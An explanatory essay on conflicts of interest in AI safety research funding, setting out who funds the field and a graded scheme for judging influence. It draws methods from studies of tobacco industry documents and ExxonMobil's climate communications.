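# How funding shapes AI safety research and public claims about AI risk, and how such influence can be detected

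## Conflicts of interest and who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them, misuse, and failures in everyday use. Many of its funders have a stake in its findings. AI companies sell the systems under study. Some donors were convinced that advanced AI is dangerous before they entered the field, and others made their fortunes from AI. Historians and public health researchers have spent decades studying how similar interests shaped research on cigarettes and fossil fuels, and much of their method applies to AI.

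A conflict of interest is a situation in which a second interest, such as money, could affect a professional judgement, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict as soon as the company's case reaches her court. She can step aside without anyone showing that she would rule unfairly, and if she does rule, her ruling may be sound.

Sometimes the second interest is part of a company's legal form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own case in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. It tells investors that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This puts the conflict on record, but readers can't learn from the passage which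 interest wins when they clash.

An argument can be correct no matter who funded it. For example, a tobacco company is right when it says that radon gas causes lung cancer. If the data and reasoning are public, sceptics can check them without considering who paid for the work. Funding matters more when readers have to take a claim on trust. They have to do this with many claims about the safety of AI models because outsiders cannot rerun the tests.

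Suppose, hypothetically, that a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A careful tester passes nine in ten safe models and three in ten unsafe ones, so a pass raises the reader's estimate that the model is safe to 9/(9+3), or 75%. If the tester is funded by the developer and has become more lenient, it might still pass nine in ten safe models but also pass six in ten unsafe ones. A pass then raises the estimate only to 9/(9+6), or 60%. This is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, but it is still evidence of safety, so the reader would be wrong to treat the pass as a sign of danger.

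A funding effect is a measured association between who paid for a study and what the study concludes. Finding one takes many studies, and the association can arise without the funder influencing the results. For example, a company may prefer to fund researchers who already agreed with it. Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that a third factor (here the researchers' prior beliefs) produces the association.

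Funding can influence which questions a field studies as well as the answers it gives. If a chatbot company paid for twenty honest studies of how criminals misuse chatbots and none of how chatbots affect lonely customers, all twenty could be correct and the public would still get a lopsided picture. Comparing the studies' conclusions would not reveal the missing research.

### Who pays

Any total for AI safety funding depends on what counts as AI safety. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff distinguish the AI ethics community, which works mainly on harms such as discrimination, opaque systems and concentrated power, from the AI safety community, which puts more weight on severe or catastrophic risks and on technical remedies. They warn that this split oversimplifies, and the two groups share concerns such as privacy and independent auditing. Still, people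 who total "AI safety funding" nearly always mean money for the AI safety community.

On that narrower definition, the amounts given by donors are the easiest to find. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

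For the other donors the handiest source is the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running digest for people who are looking for grants or want to give. It covers eleven funders, and its compiler describes the numbers as often best guesses. The six largest by expected giving, leaving aside a tie for sixth place with a new fund called Lightcone Commons, look like this:

| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
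| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | In line with Coefficient's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | $60M | $350M | Growth of a running total in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | An estimate, made when the foundation had announced $130M in grants |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | A job advertisement |
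| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M | The middle of an announced range of $20M to $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | An estimate |

All eleven together come to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals are a little too high because some of these funds give to one another, so the same dollar can be counted twice. The digest's $400 million for Coefficient in 2025 also differs from Coefficient's own $351 million, most likely because the digest adds up the public grants of two whole funds, while Coefficient counts particular lines of work. Even with errors of that size, there has been clear growth since 2017, when the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, put total spending on the field at about $9 million.

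Only part of the $250 million listed in the table for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, would be AI safety research in the sense that the other donors use. The foundation calls the relevant programme "AI Resilience", and according to the digest, it covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models.

Far larger sums may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That figure covers all charitable causes, not just AI safety.

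Spending on AI companies' own safety teams is much harder to estimate. The companies do not usually publish a separate safety budget, so outsiders have to multiply guessed headcounts by guessed salaries. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers report how they divide up their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This estimate covers only one company and one week. Anthropic also cautioned, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 noted in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the share is a poor guide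 to total effort. Nobody can convert the 6% share into a dollar figure to compare with the donors' totals.

The digest omits governments. They pay for safety research through science agencies and state bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models. Government funding sometimes includes private money. For example, the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for research on safe machine learning in 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy.

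The digest also omits the foundations that pay for work on AI's present harms. In October 2025, ten of them, including the MacArthur and Ford foundations and the Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI. The pledge covers democracy, education, culture, work and security, so it extends beyond research on harm, much as the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes more than AI safety.

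Industry groups opposed to regulation spend mostly on politics, not research. The best known is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. By then, committees that favour safety rules were also spending heavily.

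### Four grades of evidence

All of this establishes who pays whom. People who argue about AI risk often jump from there to a claim about influence, and four grades of evidence help to keep the steps apart:

1. A tie exists.
2. Output differs with funding.
3. Output changes when funding changes.
4. Documents show the funder's intent or control.

In a fictional case, a company that makes chatbots gives a university centre $5 million over five years to test chatbots for safety, and the centre thanks the company at the end of each paper. In this grade 1 case, readers know of a conflict of interest and have a reason to look harder, but the acknowledgement doesn't show whether the money had any effect.

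A sociologist then collects 50 of the centre's papers on the company's chatbots and 50 papers on the same chatbots from groups without company money. Two assistants who cannot see the funding lines rate 35 of the centre's papers as favourable (70%), against 20 of the others (40%). A 30-point gap across a hundred papers is hard to attribute to chance, so this is grade 2, a funding effect. One objection is that the company may have chosen this centre because its director had always thought the worries were overblown.

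To test that, the sociologist looks at the years before the grant, when 25 of the centre's 50 papers were favourable (50%), compared with 40% for the other groups, the same as their rate now. Ten of the thirty points were therefore there before the company paid anything, and the other twenty appeared afterwards. Safer chatbots cannot easily explain the rise, since the other groups were testing the same ones and their results did not change. This evidence is grade 3 and much stronger, though the grant could have worked through something harmless, such as paying for engineers who repaired faulty tests. The counts are also small. A cautious reader would want to see the same pattern at other centres, or see this centre's rate fall back after the grant ended.

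Years later a court releases the company's letters. In one of them a research manager asks the director to leave out a test that the newest chatbot had failed, and the director agrees. This is grade 4 evidence, which shows intent and control, and no count of papers could have supplied it. But it concerns only one test. We still don't know how many of the twenty points came from requests like that one, and the rest of the papers may be right. Whether the chatbot is safe still has to be settled by running the missing test.

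Evidence need not appear in this order. A contract that lets a funder block publication is grade 4 evidence of control as soon as someone finds it, even if the funder has never used the clause and nobody has counted any papers. The grades also apply outside industry. The sociologist would do the same work if the funder were a donor who fears AI instead of a company, and the papers were alarming instead of favourable.

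### Five questions for every funder

Five questions are enough to guide a search for evidence of any grade about companies, philanthropies, evaluators (outside organisations that test models or review safety claims) and critics: what the funder stands to gain, what it controls, whom it selects, whether the output differs, and what is disclosed.

The OpenAI Foundation has a clear financial interest in OpenAI's success. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 1% fall in the value of that stake would cost it about forty times what it gave away that year. Other donors may be exposed as well. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of Tallinn and Moskovitz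 depends heavily on AI. Chen, who founded one of the smaller funds in the digest, gives no figures for their holdings. Stan goes further, arguing that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. A nonprofit also has an interest in the risk looking grave if its donors give because they think AI could be catastrophic, and a critic known for dismissing the risk has an interest in it looking small.

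Funders vary a lot in how much control they have over the research question, the data, access to the model and the decision to publish. When OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children, the research teams kept control of their conclusions and could publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). That leaves less room for pressure on results, though OpenAI still chose the subject. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own Tinker service and lists research directions that the company finds promising. The list is explicitly open-ended, so it encourages certain research without requiring it. A company has far more say over what its own employees publish than over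 what outside researchers publish under grants like these.

Funders can shift a field through their choice of grantees, even if they never pressure them. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than applications, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Funders who think time is short have good reasons to move fast, but grants made by invitation leave few rejected applicants to serve as a comparison group for researchers seeking grade 3 evidence.

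To learn whether research output differs by funding source, someone has to compare papers with similar work funded by others, using rules for classifying them that were fixed in advance, and count the differences in both topics and conclusions. Counting only conclusions would miss any effect on the research agenda.

All of this depends on disclosure. Medical journals, for example, ask authors to report funding, employment or collaboration recent enough to fall under the journal's rules. Much of the argument about AI risk appears on company websites and internet forums, where no such rules apply. Funders' records are also incomplete. The digest's compiler counted 226 public grants by Coefficient in 2025 but did not know how much it had given in unpublished grants.

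## How tobacco companies steered research, and how their files are read

Researchers have fuller grade 4 evidence about cigarette companies' dealings with science than about any other industry's. It consists of internal documents, meaning letters, memos, contracts and reports that staff wrote for use inside the company. Most became public through lawsuits, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant papers from the other, a procedure called discovery. According to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, whistleblowers circulated some documents in the mid-1990s, and settlements in 1998, first with the state of Minnesota and a health insurer and then with the attorneys general of 46 states, released millions more.

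The University of California, San Francisco, has kept the files in an online library since 2002. The library now holds more than 18 million documents (over 140 million pages) and covers drug, chemical, food, fossil fuel and opioid companies as well as tobacco, according to Kearns (2025) in *Use of a Critical Constructivist, Community-Engaged Approach to Understand Commercial Determinants*.

### How researchers search the files

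Nobody could read all of that, so researchers start with a broad search term and work outwards. *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'*, a study of how cigarette companies tried to use a 1990 disability law, is a typical case. Its first author began by searching for the name of the law, then searched for the people, organisations and lawsuits named in the relevant documents, a method called snowball searching. The author also looked at neighbouring pages. Lawyers stamp a running number, known as a Bates number, on every page they hand over, so the pages on either side of a relevant document often come from the same batch of papers. The search ended when new terms stopped turning up new relevant documents, which researchers call saturation. By then it had found about 5,300 documents, some of them irrelevant, such as news articles.

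A larger search can take more than a year. For *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues (2012) looked for what managers at British American Tobacco privately thought about the company's social responsibility programme. They started with phrases such as "social reporting", then moved on to the names of key individuals. Their 143 search terms returned 7,987 documents, many of them duplicates, and they studied 1,784 closely.

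The next step is reading the documents, which is slower. Many of these teams read each document several times, because a memo that meant little in the first week may make sense once they have found the contract or meeting behind it. Staff also did not always write plainly. Some employees at Brown & Williamson, the American arm of British American Tobacco, used code words such as "Kintolly" and "Polar Bear" for menthol, so a search for "menthol" would miss those papers.

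Even a plainly worded memo can mislead. Fooks and colleagues warn that a remark in an email may be open to several readings, may not reflect what other senior managers thought, and may be partly driven by ambition or office politics. They therefore compared the documents with 12 confidential interviews that a market research firm had held with senior head office staff in 1996, before the programme existed. Checking was easier for the disability study because Congress publishes its hearings, committee reports and votes, so anyone can see whether an event described in a company memo took place.

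### What is missing from the archive

Tobacco companies destroyed some of their files. For this reason, McDaniel, Intinarelli and Malone (2008) expect that *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, their history of the industry's international coordinating bodies, understates what those bodies did. They pieced the history together from about 1,000 documents.

Lawyers kept other files secret through legal privilege, which allows a client to withhold confidential exchanges with a lawyer from discovery. According to Bero, lawyers at Brown & Williamson screened scientific reports from affiliated companies so that privilege would cover them. In February 1986 the company's counsel, J. K. Wells, advised that British American Tobacco should stop producing information in Canada, Germany, Brazil and other places where it could help plaintiffs. If a company followed such advice, historians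 would find no suppressed study, because nobody would have done the research.

Many tobacco companies have never had to release their internal files. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) found 8,077 scientific articles with at least one author from a tobacco company. The state-owned China National Tobacco Corporation contributed to 2,540 of them, more than any other company, but it is not among the firms whose internal files were released under the American settlements.

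The released documents are not a random sample, because plaintiffs' lawyers asked for papers that would help their cases. Researchers then quote the most telling ones. Kearns, who works with the archive, finds that researchers in this field have analysed the documents inconsistently and often describe their analysis only superficially. Studies also cover the archive unevenly. A search for "breast cancer" brought up more than 55,000 documents, yet none of the more than 800 published studies based on the archive had focused on the disease. The archive is very good for establishing that a company did something, and sometimes why, but it is a poor guide to how often companies did it.

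### From the Plaza Hotel to the Center for Indoor Air Research

In December 1953 the heads of America's leading tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because medical journals had begun to publish evidence that cigarettes were dangerous. They were joined by John W. Hill, president of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, according to The Disinformation Chronicle's *Transparency and Financial Conflicts of Interest in Science and Medicine*. Hill persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, as Braun and colleagues recount. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. It paid for science, but its founders also wanted it to amplify sceptics and reassure smokers. It hired as its associate scientific director a man who had directed research at the sugar industry's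 research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

The tobacco industry funded research into other possible causes of cancer, including hormones and "nervous tension". This was distraction research, meaning sound research that a funder pays for because it draws attention to causes other than the funder's product. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri point out in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) that even the best peer review cannot deal with it. A referee checks whether a study's conclusions follow from its data, and in a good study of hormones and cancer they do. To recognise the distraction, someone has to see the funder's reasons or notice that the funder pays for work on every cause except its own product.

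Lawyers and executives picked most of the industry's projects for their potential to protect the companies, without independent scientific review. Bero describes research that two law firms, Covington & Burling and Jacob & Medinger, funded directly on behalf of tobacco clients, including work on genetic factors in lung disease and on how stress and low-protein diets affect health. Running research through lawyers helped keep it out of discovery and kept the lawyers up to date on science that might come up in court.

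As funders, tobacco companies could abruptly end research on their own product. According to *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021), when a Philip Morris study of nicotine addiction in rats was not giving the results the company wanted, it ordered the lead scientist to close the laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish or discuss the work.

The most famous line in the archive, "Doubt is our product," comes from a 1969 proposal at Brown & Williamson, which described doubt as the best means of competing with what the public already believed about smoking. The line has become shorthand for manufactured doubt, the deliberate effort to make well-supported findings look unsettled. Because the proposal was a plan for persuading the public, it is strong evidence of what people at the company wanted smokers to think, but it provides very little evidence about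 whether any particular scientist with tobacco money distorted a result.

In 1977 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies formed the International Committee on Smoking Issues, whose members agreed to maintain that there was a "controversy" about smoking and health. McDaniel and colleagues found that the committee's own medical research group objected to the intention to pursue only research with favourable results, calling it "unethical" and "downright stupid". The board disbanded the group in September 1979. The committee also hired a British firm, METRA, to study cigarette advertising. METRA found no significant link between advertising and consumption, which suited the committee, but it also found that higher prices reduced smoking, and it refused to abandon that finding. The committee then decided not to give the European Commission the results on prices, because some governments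 might raise them. The medical group's objections show that one memo should not be treated as the view of a whole industry. The METRA documents are better evidence than most memos because they record a decision as well as an attitude.

By this time the companies were worried about secondhand smoke. In 1978 a polling firm told the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, that the long-run "antidote" was credible medical evidence that passive smoking did no harm. According to notes Bero quotes from a London meeting in February 1988, Philip Morris proposed setting up teams of scientists in key countries, organised partly by American lawyers. The teams would review the literature or do their own work on secondhand smoke to "keep the controversy alive".

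The industry also set up the Center for Indoor Air Research in the 1980s, and some of the center's documents are much harder to interpret. In a 1997 draft, the center listed reasons to fund research on asthma and allergies, including that asthma was increasing, especially among inner-city residents, and that it could be fatal. Any health charity might have given the same two reasons. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*, which cites the draft, nevertheless interprets the programme as an attempt to play down the harm from smoke. It sets the draft beside Philip Morris talking points from the same decade, which attributed children's breathing problems to damp, infections, heredity and gas cookers. This interpretation is plausible, but the two reasons would not support it without that context.

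Sometimes researchers can check the science itself. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* traces an industry-backed study of secondhand smoke through about 500 documents. It also sorts the study's published figures by smoking policy and reaches different conclusions from those the industry and its consultants reported. Sorting could matter because if most "smoking" offices allow cigarettes in only one room, the air in "smoking" offices will look fairly clean on average, however bad it is in offices where people smoke at their desks. The documents show why the industry wanted the research, but readers need the second analysis to judge whether the study's conclusions are sound.

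The industry's criticisms were sometimes right. When tobacco companies attacked the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of secondhand smoke in the early 1990s, the agency revised its report in response to the valid points. Bero, a critic of the industry, says this improved the report, but that the volume of industry comments probably delayed its release.

### The Science for Profit Model

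Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore examined whether other industries had behaved the same way. They gathered 68 sources on corporate influence over science, more than a third of them recommended by experts, and coded them line by line. They started with six labels, such as "fund", "publish" and "suppress", from an earlier comparison of five industries, and added a new label when they found a tactic that the existing ones didn't cover. One author did the initial coding, and another recoded a fifth of the papers, choosing those that needed the most careful analysis.

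The result, the Science for Profit Model, contains five broad strategies, 19 narrower ones and 64 specific tactics. It covers eight industries. The examples below all come from tobacco:

| Broad strategy | Narrower strategies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence which research people do and publish | 6 | Closing the laboratory that studied nicotine in rats |
| Influence how people interpret research | 4 | Campaigning for a rule that would disregard any risk that less than doubles |
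| Spread favourable messages and hide unfavourable evidence | 5 | Advising against research in countries where it could help plaintiffs |
| Change how policymakers use science | 2 | Lobbying to write the doubling rule into European regulation |
| Build trust in the industry, or conceal its part in the science | 2 | Recruiting scientists covertly through a law firm |

The doubling rule, under which regulators would ignore any exposure that less than doubled a risk, shows how a technical standard can serve a commercial purpose. Living or working with smokers raises the risk of lung cancer by about 20% and of heart disease by about 30%. A regulator who followed the rule would have had to ignore both increases, however many good studies had found them.

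Wells's advice from 1986 shows how a coder uses the model. The coder first asks what Wells wanted someone to do, which was to stop producing certain information in certain countries. The coder then asks why, and Wells gives the reason explicitly in the memo, which is that plaintiffs might otherwise find the information useful. Legg and colleagues put this advice under a tactic of avoiding research in countries where a company is vulnerable to lawsuits. That tactic belongs to the narrower strategy of using legal means to protect evidence from discovery, which is part of the third broad strategy in the table. Another coder might reasonably have chosen "prevent risky industry research", which comes under the first broad strategy. Both labels could apply, since a document can carry several, but each coder would have to infer a purpose, and most memo writers are less open about their purpose than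 Wells was.

Legg and colleagues found all 19 narrower strategies in tobacco, 18 in chemicals and manufacturing, 17 in fossil fuels, 16 in pharmaceuticals and medical technology, and 15 in food and drink. Alcohol and the extractive industries had 12 each, and gambling had 10. These counts don't reliably rank the industries by misconduct. Legg and colleagues say that they found more strategies in industries where lawsuits had released internal files, and that a gap may only mean that nobody has found the evidence yet.

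A more awkward problem is that parts of the list would fit almost any organisation that funds and publicises research. Suppose a cancer charity pays for studies of a new screening test, prints factsheets about them, holds a conference, briefs health ministers and trains doctors to talk to reporters. The model has a label for each of these activities. The labels are supposed to exclude the charity because they refer to "industry-favourable" messages, but a coder has to decide that a message serves the funder before applying one. That decision is almost automatic with a cigarette company, so the coder's opinion of the funder can determine the result.

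The model also has no comparison group. Legg and colleagues built it from literature about corporate influence, so they cannot say how often charities, universities or government agencies do the same things. In a fairer test, coders would read documents from both companies and non-corporate organisations, with the names removed, to see whether the companies' documents still matched more of the list.

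Some of the labels do help distinguish dishonest research funders from honest ones. Most honest funders print factsheets, but very few hide who paid for a study, bury its results or ask lawyers to keep it out of court. Matches on those tactics should therefore count for far more than a high total number of matches. The same goes for arguments about AI. An AI company and a charity that campaigns against it will both publish reports, hold events and brief officials, so both would match much of the third broad strategy. Evidence that either had concealed a funder or withheld a result should count for more than all of those matches together.

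### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in September 2017 and pledged it nearly a billion dollars. The foundation presented itself as an independent scientific organisation. American litigation had forced three earlier industry bodies, including the Center for Indoor Air Research, to close, but that litigation did not bind Philip Morris International.

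For *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (2023), Legg, Clift and Gilmore started monitoring the foundation in the month it opened, without waiting for a lawsuit. They checked its website and its grantees' websites every week for four years and collected more than 700 items, including tax returns, press releases and research papers. They then searched the material for strategies from the Science for Profit Model.

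Their most useful finding came from comparing two versions of the pledge agreement between the company and the foundation, both of which the foundation had posted online. The 2018 version described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company, while the 2020 version described it as "free from improper influence". The 2020 version also said that nothing in that section stopped the foundation from exchanging information or interacting with the company to advance the foundation's purpose.

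A researcher can compare two versions of an agreement by marking every change and asking what the new wording permits that the old wording ruled out. In this case, the new wording permits influence that the parties consider proper, and the contract leaves them plenty of room to decide what that is. Legg and colleagues conclude that the company was exerting influence and reserved the right to do so. The change in wording is much better evidence that the company reserved the right than that it exerted influence. A lawyer might also have made the change for accuracy. The 2018 agreement already made the funding conditional on research into "tobacco harm reduction", meaning less harmful ways of using nicotine, so a promise of no influence whatsoever had never been quite true. Either way, two public documents were enough to show that the foundation's independence was narrower than its public description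 suggested. Anyone with two dated versions of an agreement between an AI company and an outside tester could make the same comparison.

The restriction to harm reduction kept the foundation's research away from other ways of reducing smoking, such as higher taxes, without anyone having to interfere with a result. Legg and colleagues coded the articles that the foundation had funded and found all seven types of "safe" research in the model, including work that treats smoking as a problem of individual choice and work that presents industry products as the solution. They give examples of each type but no counts, and they didn't compare the articles with work from other funders. Readers therefore can't tell how common each type was, or whether it was more common than elsewhere.

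The evidence on publishing is more concrete. On one platform where authors invite their own reviewers, the foundation invited one of its grantees, who gave an entirely positive review and disclosed no conflict of interest. The other reviewer asked for several revisions. In 2020 the journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* ran nine papers on the international tobacco treaty, all by the foundation's staff or grantees. The journal did not declare that its editor-in-chief and the guest editor both had financial links to the foundation. The publisher later attached an expression of concern to all nine papers. Legg and colleagues say it is unclear whether the links improperly affected publication.

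They also don't claim that the foundation or its grantees intended to serve the tobacco industry, and they take no position on whether newer nicotine products reduce harm. That restraint is sensible, because they relied mainly on public documents and were unlikely to find covert activity. But it is slightly at odds with their conclusion that people should regard the foundation as an "industry-influenced scientific lobby group".

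The researchers also have a stake in the argument. Two of the three had developed the model they were applying, and their research group at the University of Bath campaigns against the industry's involvement in science. This doesn't make their reading of the contract wrong, and anyone can check it by comparing the two versions. But a test of the model by people who had no part in building it would be valuable.

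### Twenty-four leaked documents

A former employee of Philip Morris Japan later supplied 24 contracts, emails, invoices, presentations and reports from 2012 to 2020, which were closer to the material in the older archives. For *Keep it a secret* (Braznell, Laurence and colleagues, 2024), three researchers independently coded these documents using the model's specific tactics, then met with a fourth to settle their disagreements. *Keep it a secret* does not report how often the three agreed before that meeting. The team, which again included Gilmore, also checked the documents against sources outside the company. They confirmed names and jobs through university websites and LinkedIn, looked for the studies in trial registries and publication databases, and searched conference programmes for the people in the emails.

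The documents describe a study of how people in Japan give up smoking. Academics at Kyoto University carried it out between 2017 and 2019, and Philip Morris Japan paid for it through CMIC, a contract research company. According to Braznell and colleagues, the emails suggest that all three parties knew where the money came from but attributed it to CMIC. Company employees reviewed the outline of the study and suggested amendments. The coders labelled the episode as covert research, concealed funding and control over a study's design. The first two labels fit well, but "control" seems a strong word for suggested amendments unless the academics had to accept them.

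Philip Morris Japan also paid a consultancy, FTI-Innovations, three million yen a month (about £20,000) between 2014 and 2019. The firm's director was a professor at the University of Tokyo. Its work included building relationships with influential scientists and promoting the company's research at academic events. In June 2019 an employee told the company's president that the director had urged staff to keep the arrangement "a secret". Philip Morris International investigated and concluded that nobody had breached its policies.

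Some of the coding applies the model very broadly. When American regulators allowed the company to sell its heated tobacco device, IQOS, employees emailed the news to an official at Japan's health ministry. The coders matched this to two tactics, shaping the research priorities of outside bodies and infiltrating decision-making. Braznell and colleagues say only that the email "may be" such an attempt. Companies routinely tell regulators about favourable decisions abroad, and this decision was public. The team also rewrote the model's tactic on research into public opinion to cover interviews with medical experts.

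The hidden money for the Kyoto study is far stronger evidence. Two of the academics later published a paper on heated tobacco in which they declared funding from CMIC but did not mention Philip Morris, so a reader who checked the disclosure would not have learned of the tobacco company's involvement. It is unclear whether that involvement changed any results, because the documents contain no findings from the Kyoto study and Braznell and colleagues could not find any publication that reported them.

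## Comparing what companies say in private and in public

Internal documents can also show what people at a company believed about a risk while the company was telling the public something else. A single memo can't establish this, so researchers use content analysis, coding many texts by fixed rules to count and compare their positions. The best-known example concerns the oil company ExxonMobil.

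### Coding 187 ExxonMobil texts

In 2015 journalists at Inside Climate News published internal papers in which Exxon's scientists had discussed global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil accused its critics of cherry-picking, posted some of the papers itself along with a list of its scientists' publications, and challenged people to read them and make up their own minds. In response, Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared these texts with "advertorials", paid advertisements written like opinion pieces, that the company ran in *The New York Times*.

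Supran and Oreskes looked for four claims: that global warming is real, that humans cause it, that it is serious, and that it can be solved. They coded the first two together. Earlier research had found that belief in these four claims predicts how much people worry about the climate and whether they support climate policies.

The researchers read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each text, and as much of the rest as they needed. They marked every passage that acknowledged or doubted a claim. An acknowledgement could be implicit, so a paper about removing carbon dioxide from the air counted if it assumed that the gas causes warming. They then labelled the whole text as acknowledging, doubting, mixing the two, or taking no position.

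Doubt about global warming was more reasonable in 1980 than in 2000, so they excused doubt that the world was warming in texts from 1990 or earlier, and doubt that humans were the cause in texts from 1995 or earlier. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, first reached those two conclusions in 1990 and 1995, respectively.

One author coded all 187 texts. As a check, both authors independently coded 36 of them and agreed on the overall label 89% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85. That is high, but both coders were also making the paper's argument, and they could easily tell which texts were advertisements. Coders with no stake in the result would have been a better check.

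On whether warming is real and human-caused, the results were as follows:

| Kind of text | Texts | Took a position | Acknowledged | Most common other position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | Reasonable doubt, 3 (15%) |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | Mixed, 5 (11%) |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | Mixed and doubt, 6 each (17%) |
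| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | Doubt, 21 (81%) |

In an internal briefing from 1982, for example, Exxon found no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming, but its best estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by about 1.3 to 3.1°C. In a 1997 advertorial, Mobil told readers that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

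The advertorials also reached far more people. The newspaper had millions of readers, while half of the company's peer-reviewed publications had 21 citations or fewer.

The results for the other two claims were less consistent. Supran and Oreskes found that 64% of advertorials contained doubt that warming could be solved, compared with only 3% of peer-reviewed publications. On whether warming was serious, the differences between the four kinds of text could have been due to chance (p = 0.11), partly because only ten of the peer-reviewed publications discussed the effects of warming.

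Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public but had not suppressed climate science, since its scientists had published their work and contributed to the field. Retellings often miss the second conclusion.

### ExxonMobil's objections

In 2020 the same journal published a comment by Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president of research and development. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, Swarup objected that the study covered only a tiny share of the advertorials and that the environmental group Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" them. He also objected that it treated Exxon and Mobil as one company. The two merged only in 1999, so the study had compared Exxon's internal papers with advertisements that mostly came from Mobil.

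*Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) answered the sampling objection with a larger set of advertisements. A newspaper archive search for advertisements that mentioned the companies or climate terms brought the total to 1,448, of which 267 were relevant and were coded. Between 1989 and 2004, the period of the original sample, 39 advertorials took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused, and 28 of them (72%) expressed doubt. The original figure of 81% was therefore somewhat too high, but the conclusion still held.

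The objection about the merger was stronger. Only 16 of those 39 advertorials date from 2000 or later, and before then the advertiser was nearly always Mobil. Supran and Oreskes answered it in two ways. First, they looked at the merged company alone. They found that 12 of its 16 advertorials from 2000 to 2004 (75%) expressed doubt, while the company's scientists kept publishing papers that accepted human-caused warming. In 2004, for example, one paper discussed disposing of carbon dioxide to limit climate change, and an advertorial said that scientific uncertainties still limited any objective assessment of the human role.

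Second, they looked for evidence of what Mobil had known. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) cites a 1983 Mobil status report that noted "considerable scientific uncertainty" but also reported estimates that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C. In 1995 Mobil helped write an industry group's primer on climate science, which described the contrarian theories as unconvincing. Two years later, Mobil ran the advertorial in which it claimed not to know what role greenhouse gases might play.

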